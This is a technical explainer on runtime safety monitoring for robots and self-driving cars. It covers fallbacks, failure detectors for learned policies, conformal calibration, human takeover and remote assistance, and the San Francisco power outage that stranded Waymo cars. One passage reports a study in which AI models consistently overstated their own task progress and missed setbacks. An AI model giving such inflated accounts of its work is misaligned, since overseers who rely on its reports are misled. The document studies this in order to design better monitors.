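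This remedy leads to the most common complaint about runtime assurance, that it makes machines too cautious. Suppose the drink robot's gentle braking varies with the load and may be only 0.7 m/s². A gentle stop from 1.2 m/s then takes 4.89 m instead of 4.42 m, or 5.74 m if the designer also allows for people who walk at 2.0 m/s. These two modest allowances use up almost all the space between 4.42 m and the 6 m threshold, so the robot would brake for many people who would never have come near it. Computed safe sets can also be too cautious. Hobbs and colleagues note that for complex machines they may be far smaller than the true set of recoverable states. Adelard notes that tight limits on an AI system's behaviour give up some of the benefit of using AI.

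In the SOTER experiments, the drone completed a test course in 10 s with the unprotected policy (which could crash), 24 s with the backup controller alone, and 14 s with the two combined. The combination therefore took 40% longer than the risky policy but 42% less time than flying cautiously throughout. In the long simulation, the nominal controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. That share depends on returning control to them after each rescue and on surroundings that seldom require a rescue, so it would be lower in a corridor full of people.

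A check made during operation can also be less cautious than one made in advance, because it uses the actual speed, load and distance instead of the worst values for the whole trip. More frequent checks also help, though Desai and colleagues warn that very short intervals can make control switch back and forth more often. Assuming that the policy issues only sensible commands would also delay the handover, but it would give up the method's main benefit, because the guarantee would then depend on the part that nobody can verify.

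Improving the fallback is usually better than relaxing the assumptions. If the drink robot's response delay fell from 0.4 s to 0.2 s, a gentle stop from 1.2 m/s would need 3.86 m instead of 4.42 m. Slowing to 0.5 m/s and then stopping gently involves two delays, so the distance needed would fall by more, from 5.26 m to 4.28 m, which is less than a single gentle stop needs now.

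## Building the monitors and setting their thresholds

A fallback helps only if a monitor triggers it in time. Many monitors are easy to build because the machine can measure the relevant quantity directly, such as the distance to a person, the force on the arm, the age of a camera frame or the charge in a battery. It is much harder to monitor whether a learned policy is about to fail at its task, because no sensor measures that. The monitor has to estimate it from indirect signs, and the designer has to set the threshold from records of past runs instead of from physics.

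A failure detector for a learned policy can't replace a distance or force monitor. Researchers train and test these detectors on runs labelled by whether the robot completed its task, so a run in which the drink robot brushes against someone and then delivers the drink would count as a success.

### Comparing a measurement with a limit

A distance monitor only has to compare the measured gap with the required distance. A force monitor is harder to design because normal work also produces force. A 0.4 kg cup weighs about 4 N in the drink robot's gripper, and a hard stop adds about 0.8 N in the direction of travel. If the monitor subtracts these expected forces, it can react to an unexpected push of 2 or 3 N. A monitor that used the raw reading would need a limit above 4 N.

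A monitor has to measure a camera frame's age from when the picture was taken, since the frame may have waited in a queue. A frozen camera can also send an old picture with a new time stamp. Real images contain slight noise, so two identical frames in a row are a good sign that the camera has frozen. Battery voltage dips whenever the motors accelerate, so a battery monitor should average the voltage over several seconds.

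Even a very reliable check produces frequent false alarms if it runs often enough. Suppose the drink robot's scanner program wrongly reports a person in 0.1% of scans. At ten scans a second, it makes 600 checks a minute. If the errors are independent, the chance of a minute without a false alarm is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%, so the robot would react to a person who wasn't there in about 45% of minutes. To keep false alarms to one in an eight-hour day, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 288,000.

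A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several positive readings in a row. If errors are independent, two false positives in a row would occur about once in 28 hours of driving, and three in a row about once in three years. Each extra reading delays the response by 0.1 s, which adds 0.28 m to the required distance.

Real errors often come in bursts, though. If reflections from a glass door produce a phantom person for a full second each time, ten readings in a row are wrong. The same 0.1% error rate then gives a burst in about 6% of minutes, and requiring two or three readings in a row hardly helps. Before relying on this remedy, the designer should find out how long false readings last.

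Some conditions sound simple but have no obvious sensor, such as "the gripper is holding the cup" on a robot without fingertip sensors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the camera image with reference pictures. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar scenes get similar lists. The monitor measures the distance between the current list and those of the reference pictures. In one example, the reference pictures show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427, passing the threshold in the frame where the gripper has closed on the object. There is no guarantee that these distances reflect the distinction the designer cares about, and the designer has to set the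 threshold from examples, as with detectors for learned policies.

### Signs that a learned policy is failing

A failure detector computes a score from its inputs at every step of a run and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in the inputs they use.

**Disagreement between plans.** Many VLAs make a new plan before the old one has run out, so successive plans overlap. If a policy plans to lift a cup by the handle, and half a second later by the rim, it may well fail to do either. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor from 2024 with two parts. The first, STAC, checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap, and needs no examples of failure. But a policy can also fail while its plans agree, for instance by carrying a drink smoothly to the wrong room. The second part therefore uses a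 vision-language model, which takes images and text, to check whether the task is progressing.

FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) combines uncertainty about the policy's next actions with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. It estimates the uncertainty from many plans that the policy generates for the same moment. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses random network distillation (RND), in which engineers train one network to copy the output of another, random network on data from successful runs. The copy becomes less accurate on data that differ from those runs.

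**Internal activations.** A VLA computes long lists of numbers as it turns an image into movement, and these can show signs of trouble before the movement does. SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes these numbers from just before the VLA's last layer, and a small network turns them into a failure score (*SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026). This adds almost no computing time, but it requires access to the VLA's internals and failed runs to train on.

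The failed runs are a problem because each has a single label for the whole run. If the robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, a detector that learns from the label "failed" treats the good grasp as a sign of failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with two requirements. Its highest score in a failed run must exceed its highest score in a successful one, and within a failed run the average score must be higher after the score's sharpest rise than before it. The detector learned roughly where each failure began, although nobody had marked this in its training data.

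**The action stream.** Another kind of monitor reads only the commands sent to the motors, so it works with any policy. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested several such measures on three simulated policies. The most useful was the reversal rate, the share of steps at which a joint's command changes sign. If a joint receives the commands +3, +2, −2, +1, −1 and −2, it reverses at three of five steps, which suggests that the policy is not settling on one motion. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes. The third measure in the table counts how often a command exceeds a speed limit.

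| Measure | VQ-BeT (picks from a fixed set of movement codes) | ACT (predicts chunks of movement) | Diffusion Policy (refines noise into a smooth movement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Speed limits are still necessary to protect people and gearboxes, but exceeding them is a poor predictor of task failure. Gupta calculated each measure over a whole run, so the results don't show that reversals give any early warning. A robot that fails early and then moves back and forth until time runs out would also have a high reversal rate. ACT also did a different task from the other two policies, which may explain part of the difference between its results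 and theirs.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to compare pictures from before and after each step of a task and judge whether the step had worked. It learned from about 36,000 examples of successes and artificially created failures. On three sets of real-world images it hadn't trained on, it judged 77% to 86% of steps correctly. Each check took 4.3 s on a powerful graphics processor when the model wrote out its reasoning, and 0.68 s in a slightly less accurate version that didn't. The drink robot covers 5.2 m in 4.3 s. Such a checker is useful between steps, for instance to confirm that the robot has picked up the right cup, but it's too slow to catch a slip.

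**Predicted consequences.** A scene can look normal when the policy proposes a bad movement. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called ReAP for this case. Its image detector compresses the current camera image into a short summary and scores it. A separate predictor uses the image data and the proposed movements to estimate what the summary will be after the robot has carried them out. The detector's scoring network also scores this predicted summary, and either score can raise the alarm. When the team gave the predictor movements from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it does use the proposed movements. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one.) Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of 10 didn't help, and made the alarms slightly later.

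### How the detectors compare

Liu and colleagues tested several detectors on two widely used VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA, running LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated handling tasks. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The time of the first alarm is the share of the run completed before it, averaged over failed runs, with a missed failure counted as 100%.

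| Detector | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: first alarm | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: first alarm | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 58% | 24% | not applicable | not applicable | 224 ms |
| RND alone | 87% | 41% | 72% | 60% | 83 ms |
| FIPER | 87% | 52% | 81% | 81% | 225 ms |
| SAFE | 87% | 38% | 69% | 64% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 87% | 40% | 77% | 33% | 81 ms |

The team measured the times with a third VLA, π0.5. Running π0.5 takes 67 ms of every check except the one by ReAP's image detector, which runs separately in 10 ms. STAC and FIPER are slow because they require the VLA to generate many plans.

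With π0, four of the five detectors are equally accurate and differ mainly in when they raise the alarm. STAC's early alarms are of little use because it can hardly distinguish failed runs from successful ones. With OpenVLA, the choice is harder because the most accurate detector, FIPER, raises its first alarm, on average, four-fifths of the way through the run. ReAP makes more errors but raises the alarm much sooner.

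The absolute figures depend heavily on the test. SAFE reached a balanced accuracy of 69% with OpenVLA in Liu and colleagues' test, but 82% when Park and colleagues tested it with the same VLA on seven of the same ten tasks. The two teams collected different runs and set different thresholds, and Liu and colleagues also changed SAFE's training labels. Park and colleagues' own detector reached 85% on those tasks and 83% on tasks it had not trained on. A designer can use such studies to shortlist detectors, but has to measure them again on the actual robot.

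On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates, with 40 test runs per task. The monitor only recorded alarms and never stopped the robot, so the experiment didn't measure whether stopping would have prevented damage.

### Asking the agent how it is doing

Having the AI model that directs the task report on its own progress would be cheaper. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model directed a simulated character through 100 household tasks. At every step, it reported which of the task's requirements it had met, whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or undone something, and which requirements it expected to meet by the end. It also gave its confidence in each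 answer. In about half of the runs, the simulator caused at least one unannounced problem, such as a door that didn't open or an object that fell from the character's hand.

All eight models overestimated their progress, and the error grew as the task went on. In the last third of a run, their estimates were 11 to 22 percentage points too high. They recognised real progress fairly well but often reported progress when there was none, for instance after picking up and eating an aubergine when the task was to eat bread. They also missed losses of progress. One model correctly reported that it had picked up a mop, but when the mop fell, it reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

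These errors are most likely in the situations a monitor is meant to catch. For example, a drink robot whose cup has fallen might interpret its empty gripper as a sign that it has completed the delivery. A larger model is not necessarily a better judge of its own progress. Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Sonnet 5.5 both at the tasks and at judging its progress.

The confidence figures do contain some information. Pooled over all runs, every model was more confident on average in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, although Gemini was close to chance when judging single actions. Yang and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with a simple formula fitted to other tasks. Gemini's average gap between confidence and accuracy for single actions fell from 20 percentage points to 0.03, but only because the formula gave almost every answer about the same confidence, which made the corrected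 figures useless for deciding which answer to check.

A designer can have the robot look again or ask a person when the VLA's confidence is low, but high confidence should never clear a monitored condition. The drink robot's "no progress" monitor therefore uses the measured distance to the destination rather than the VLA's progress estimate.

### Conformal calibration

A failure score has no natural threshold. A score of 0.7 may be alarming for one policy and ordinary for another. *Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold that keeps the share of successful runs with a false alarm at or below a chosen rate, α. The simplest version has four steps:

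1. Collect successful runs that the detector did not train on, under the conditions in which the robot will work.
2. Run the detector on each one and note the highest score it reaches.
3. Sort these highest scores from lowest to highest.
4. With *n* runs, use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 successful deliveries and α = 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the robot makes another successful delivery under the same conditions, that delivery's highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the old and new scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

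The number of successful runs, *n*, limits how strict α can be. The smallest possible α is 1/(*n* + 1), so 5% needs 19 runs, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999. Liu and colleagues had only 20 calibration runs for two of their three real tasks, so α could be no lower than about 5% for those tasks.

A single threshold for the whole run can be wasteful, because scores naturally rise in difficult phases such as setting down a cup. *Functional* conformal calibration lets the threshold vary with time. Park and colleagues split the successful runs into two groups. From one group they calculate the average score μ(*t*) at each moment and the typical spread σ(*t*) around it, leaving out extreme runs. For each run in the other group, they find the largest value of

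(*s*(*t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*)

where *s*(*t*) is the score. They then choose a number *h* that all but a share α of these largest values stay below. The threshold at each moment is

μ(*t*) + *h*·σ(*t*)

Suppose *h* is 1.6. While the robot drives along an empty corridor, its average score is 0.20 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.28. While it sets down the cup, the average is 0.35 and the spread is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.59. A score of 0.4 would raise an alarm in the corridor but not at the table. In tests with π0, varying the threshold this way raised the detector's balanced accuracy to 89%, from 73% with one calibrated threshold. It made little difference with OpenVLA.

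Both versions limit false alarms per run, however many checks the run contains, because they use the highest value in each run. This avoids the problem of the scanner program with 600 checks a minute. A designer who calibrates each moment separately to a 5% false-alarm rate will get false alarms in more than 5% of runs.

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so it does not indicate how many failures the detector catches. Even a detector that produced random numbers could satisfy it. The guarantee is also an average over all the conditions in the calibration runs, so an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean 2% for most deliveries and 20% for those that pass the glass door.

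### When conditions change

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the new run could just as well have been one of the old ones. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, and it fails when the lighting, the objects, the instructions or the policy itself changes. Suppose low winter sun raises the highest score of every delivery by 0.1, and 30 of the 99 calibration runs peaked less than 0.1 below the threshold. The share of successful deliveries with a false alarm rises from about 4% to about 34%. If a change lowers the scores instead, the detector misses failures, which is worse because nobody sees any sign of it.

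Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the effect on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and new tasks. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over nine values of α. Their system, SAFECAST, is a version of SAFE that also trains and calibrates on runs with deliberate changes, such as an extra toy on the table or a reworded instruction.

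| Method | Real arm with π0 | Real arm with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Call every run a failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Adding the changed runs clearly improved the detector. But with π0, about 58% of the test runs must have failed, and even the improved detector did worse than calling every run a failure. A robot that fails this often isn't ready for service, whatever monitor it has. SAFECAST also covers only the kinds of change its designers thought of, and it doesn't restore the mathematical guarantee.

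A new version of the policy is also a change in conditions, so the team should recalibrate the monitor after every update. When Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated ReAP on π0 and then used it with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% for a version made for OpenVLA. A detector that uses a policy's internal activations is probably even more sensitive to policy changes, because retraining can change what those activations mean.

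The robot can also check for a change in conditions by itself. The software in Gupta's study uses a running total called CUSUM, which a designer could apply to deliveries. With α = 5%, each delivery whose score passes the threshold adds 0.95 to the total, and every other delivery subtracts 0.05 but never takes the total below zero. Under the original conditions, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. If 34% of deliveries pass the threshold, as in the winter sun, the total grows by about 0.29 per delivery and passes a limit of 3 after about ten deliveries. The robot can then slow down and ask for a recalibration. The total would also rise if the policy had started to fail more often, so someone has to look at the runs before changing the threshold.

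### How many alarms are real

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 fail and the detector catches 9 of them. It also raises a false alarm in about 50 of the 990 successful runs. So only 9 of about 59 alarms, or 15%, are real.

When failures are rare, the share of alarms that signal real failures depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Catching every failure would raise this share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%.

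This can be hard to see in research results, because the policies tested fail often. OpenVLA failed in 46% of runs in Liu and colleagues' test, and at that rate 94% of the same detector's alarms would be real. As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms is false, and staff who have answered six false alarms may well ignore the seventh alarm.

Combining two detectors can help if their errors are independent. If each has the rates in the example and the robot reacts only when both raise an alarm, it catches about 8 of the 10 failures with about 2.5 false alarms, so 77% of its alarms are real. But two detectors that use the same camera image will often be wrong at the same time. ReAP instead reacts when either of its two scores is high. With OpenVLA, its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through the run, compared with 41% for the predictor alone.

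### One score, two thresholds

If an alarm is correct 15% of the time, it may justify slowing the machine down but is a poor reason to halt it. The designer can therefore set two thresholds on one failure score, a low one that triggers a feedback action and a high one that triggers a terminal action.

Suppose the drink robot's detector has the rates above at its low threshold. At the high threshold, it catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.2% of successful deliveries. Out of 1,000 deliveries:

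| Highest score in the delivery | Failed deliveries | Successful deliveries | Share that fail | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low threshold | 1 | about 940 | 0.1% | None |
| Between the thresholds | 3 | about 48 | 6% | Speed limit of 0.6 m/s |
| Above the high threshold | 6 | about 2 | 75% | Braking program takes over |

Under the expected-loss rule with the example losses, adjusting is best when the probability of a real hazard is between 1.4% and 25%, and halting is best above 25%. Both responses in the table are consistent with these ranges.

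With two thresholds, the robot slows unnecessarily 48 times and stops unnecessarily twice. The speed limit adds at most 17 s in a 20 m corridor, so the 48 slowdowns add at most about 14 minutes in total. If the robot halted at the low threshold instead, and a staff member took five minutes to release it each time, the 50 false stops would delay it by about four hours.

The designer can set both thresholds by conformal calibration, but the higher one needs far more data. Calibrating for a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 19 successful runs, and 0.2% takes 499. A new robot could start with one cautious threshold and add the second after a few hundred deliveries.

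Slowing down can itself change the score. If the data used for the VLA and the detector include few slow runs, driving at 0.6 m/s may look unusual and push the score over the high threshold, halting the robot because it slowed down. The calibration runs should include slow ones. The speed limit also needs hysteresis, as it does with distance.

Three of the failed deliveries trigger only a speed limit, and one triggers no response. This is acceptable only because the distance, slip and "no progress" monitors work separately and can still halt the robot.

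### Early warning and false stops

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark when an irreversible mistake first appeared in each failed run, to find out whether alarms come early enough. Four researchers who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of these judgements. On average, the mistake came 40% of the way through a failed run with OpenVLA and 48% with π0.

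For the failures it caught, their detector raised the alarm before the mistake by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. One version of SAFE was late in three of four settings, by up to 27% of the run.

An alarm that comes before the mistake may still leave too little time to respond. On the drink robot's 17 s trip along a 20 m corridor, a warning of 2% of the trip gives 0.3 s, and one of 8% gives 1.3 s. The robot needs 1.0 s for a hard stop and 1.9 s for a gentle one. With the shortest warning, the wheels would not have begun to slow before the mistake. With the longest, the robot could stop in time only by braking hard, which would spill the drink. A gripper can react faster, so the same warning might be enough to tighten a grip.

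False alarms can do more than waste time. Pacaud and colleagues tested a real robot arm on three tasks, using a vision-language model to trigger a new plan or another attempt whenever it flagged a failure. In half of the runs, a person moved or swapped objects during the task.

| Checker | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| General model without special training | 28 | 25 |
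| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained checker helped greatly when people interfered but did harm when they didn't, probably because it interrupted steps that had gone well. A team that tested it only with disturbances would have concluded it was an improvement. The checker's alarms led only to feedback actions. If each alarm had halted the robot, every false one would have ended a task that might have succeeded.

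For most robots, it makes sense to use a learned detector mainly for early responses that disrupt little, and to leave last-moment stops to monitors that measure something directly. A failure score can also be useful without a threshold. In simulation, Park and colleagues had π0 propose several plans at each step and carried out the one with the lowest score, which raised its success rate from 83% to 87%. In this design, a wrong score leads to a slightly worse plan but never causes a false stop.

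## Handing control to people and restarting

Many responses to a monitored condition depend on a person, such as a driver who takes the wheel, a remote operator who answers a question, or a staff member who releases a stopped robot. As with any other fallback, the designer should specify the person's response time, failure rate, and limit on how many machines they can handle at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

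There are three common arrangements, and they place very different demands on the machine.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who controls the machine | What the machine must do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a user | Drives from the seat, or moves the robot by hand | The user | Operate safely until the user is ready, or stop if they never are |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes over a network | The remote operator | Stop safely if the connection fails |
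| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The nominal policy | Stay safe without an answer |

Takeover and remote driving end the nominal policy's control. Remote assistance is a feedback action, because the policy keeps driving and can reject the advice.

### How long a driver needs

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may do something else but has to take over on request. The regulation calls this request a transition demand, and it works as follows:

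1. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event or a failure, it issues the demand on detection.
2. The system keeps driving and may slow down. It must escalate the warning within 4 s.
3. If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 s after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start at once.

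At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in those 10 s. Braking at 4 m/s², the regulation's target maximum, takes another 9 s and 163 m. The demand therefore has to begin at least 524 m before the exit.

The car must also check in advance that a driver is available to respond. It must detect at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 s, it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign, 55 s could pass before the minimal risk manoeuvre starts, during which the car travels about 2 km. This is acceptable only if the system can drive safely throughout. UNECE's proposal *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the newer UN rules for automated driving.

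The 10 s is a minimum wait before the fallback, and experiments suggest that it is enough for most drivers but not all. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 s. The averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s, and drivers with a handheld device took longer. Many of these experiments involved an emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 s when they were under no time pressure.

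Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 s before an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 s to steer steadily again. A car that switches off all assistance when the driver touches the wheel therefore hands over too early. UN Regulation 157 requires emergency braking and similar systems to stay on after the handover. It also lets the car end automated driving during a transition only if the driver is holding the wheel and attentive, or clearly overrides the system.

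### Remote driving and remote advice

Remote driving adds a network delay to the operator's reaction time. If the video takes 0.25 s to reach the operator and the command takes 0.25 s to return, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 6.9 m during the network delay alone. At 16 km/h, it moves 2.2 m.

Companies that allow remote driving therefore restrict it to very low speeds. Several operators described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Tesla lets a remote operator take control only as a last resort and only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, so the car must first slow almost to a standstill by itself. The remote operator can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving at all. Its staff only advise, and if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

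Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, also relies on remote assistants who advise its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay from the cars was about 0.15 s to centres in the United States and 0.25 s to centres abroad.

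The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, criticises such differences in delay and notes that no federal standard limits them. Delay matters a great deal for remote driving, but when an assistant is advising a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with the time the assistant needs to understand the scene. Waiting for a free assistant can take far longer still. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which is more worrying because outsiders cannot judge whether the staffing is adequate without that information.

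Assistants also make mistakes. The same report cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car did not reject this information, although the companies say their cars reject dangerous advice. Even a low error rate can lead to frequent errors across a large fleet. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour for 12 hours a day. If assistants give a wrong answer once in 500 requests and the cars reject 90% of the wrong answers, the cars still accept about two wrong answers a day. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and the assistant must be judged on whether they are safe enough together. A designer should therefore test them together, including with wrong and late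 answers.

Workload limits also have to account for fatigue. May Mobility, a smaller robotaxi company, gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

### A deadline for every request

Every request to a person needs a deadline and an automatic fallback in case nobody answers. The deadline should depend on how long the machine can safely wait, which may be much less than the time people usually take to respond. A car on an empty side street could wait a minute, but one at the front of a queue at a junction might have only a few seconds before it blocks other traffic.

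The machine should also ask for help while it can still carry out its fallback. Suppose a car approaching a junction at 10 m/s detects from 100 m away that the traffic lights are off. If it asks immediately, it can wait several seconds for an answer and still pull over before the junction. If it asks only at the stop line, it may have no free kerb beside it and a queue behind it, so its only immediate fallback is to stay where it is.

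If the deadline passes without an answer, the car should do something that doesn't depend on one, such as turning into a quieter street or parking. The connection can also fail during a request, in which case cars from Motional, another robotaxi developer, start a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in the street with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his home.

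The cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

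In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) set out what happened that day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
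| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and has cars park or return to their depots |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals, but the filing gives no breakdown. Even if only a tenth were at dark signals, that would be about 160 long stops at junctions.

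The outage also overloaded the phone line through which emergency services reach Waymo. At a hearing in March 2026, the city's head of emergency management said city dispatchers had called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives directly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. A 2024 California law gave operators until July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

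At the hearing, Waymo explained that it had not suspended the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but they delayed the suspension until almost an hour after the surge in requests.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figures.

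These changes address the surge well, but the filing doesn't mention a deadline for the wait itself. According to the filing, the cars wait until an assistant deals with their request, which usually happens promptly. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo adds that the cars resolve most requests themselves before an answer arrives. The dangerous cases are those in which the car can't resolve the request and the assistant is busy. Marking a blackout region would not help in these cases if the next surge had a different cause, such as smoke or flooding.

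The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not. In the usual classification, a level 4 system reaches a safe state by itself, while a level 3 system depends on a person to take over. Smith has long proposed a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, so that companies could not call every standstill a safe fallback.

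### When one cause affects many machines

The outage shows why a response that works for one machine can fail for a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and each sends one request for help an hour on average. Ten assistants handle the requests, taking 30 s for each. They receive about 13 requests a minute and can answer 20, so they keep up.

Now a power cut makes each car ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars on the move, 40 requests arrive a minute. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped, each for about 20 minutes, and the 400 still driving send only 20 requests a minute. Twice as many assistants would only just keep up with the original 40, even without the extra requests caused by congestion around stopped cars.

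A company can't foresee such a surge from its ordinary records. If the cars requested help independently, at an average of 13 requests a minute, a minute with 40 requests would occur about once in 650 years, so a staffing plan based on those records would look very safe. Better driving software can make the problem worse, because when the cars need less help on normal days, the company can employ fewer assistants, which leaves less capacity for a surge.

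A power cut, a faulty software update, an error in a shared map, sudden ice, or the loss of a mobile network or satellite positioning can trigger the same condition in many machines at once. For each condition, the designer should ask what would happen if it became true in every machine in the same minute.

The fallback also needs checking at this scale, because one car parked at the kerb is harmless but 400 cars looking for a kerb may fill every free space and then block the lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might mean moving another first. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would.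 For example, a first-come, first-served queue could make a car that is blocking a fire station wait behind fifty cars on quiet streets.

A fleet therefore needs monitored conditions of its own, with both kinds of response. If requests about dark traffic signals in one district reach three times the normal rate, the operator can take a feedback action by no longer sending cars there and giving the remaining ones a simpler rule. If the average wait passes a limit, say one minute, the cars can leave the district or park in stages, starting with those closest to junctions and emergency routes. Both responses should start automatically, because the people who would otherwise decide are busy with the surge. Each car also needs its own deadline in case the fleet's control centre fails.

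### Resetting and restarting

Industrial safety practice separates a *reset*, which clears the stop and makes the machine ready to run, from a *restart*, which sets it moving again. Suppose a worker walks through a light curtain into a robot's work area. The robot stops, but once the worker is inside, the beams are clear again. If the robot restarted when the beams cleared, it would start moving with the worker next to it.

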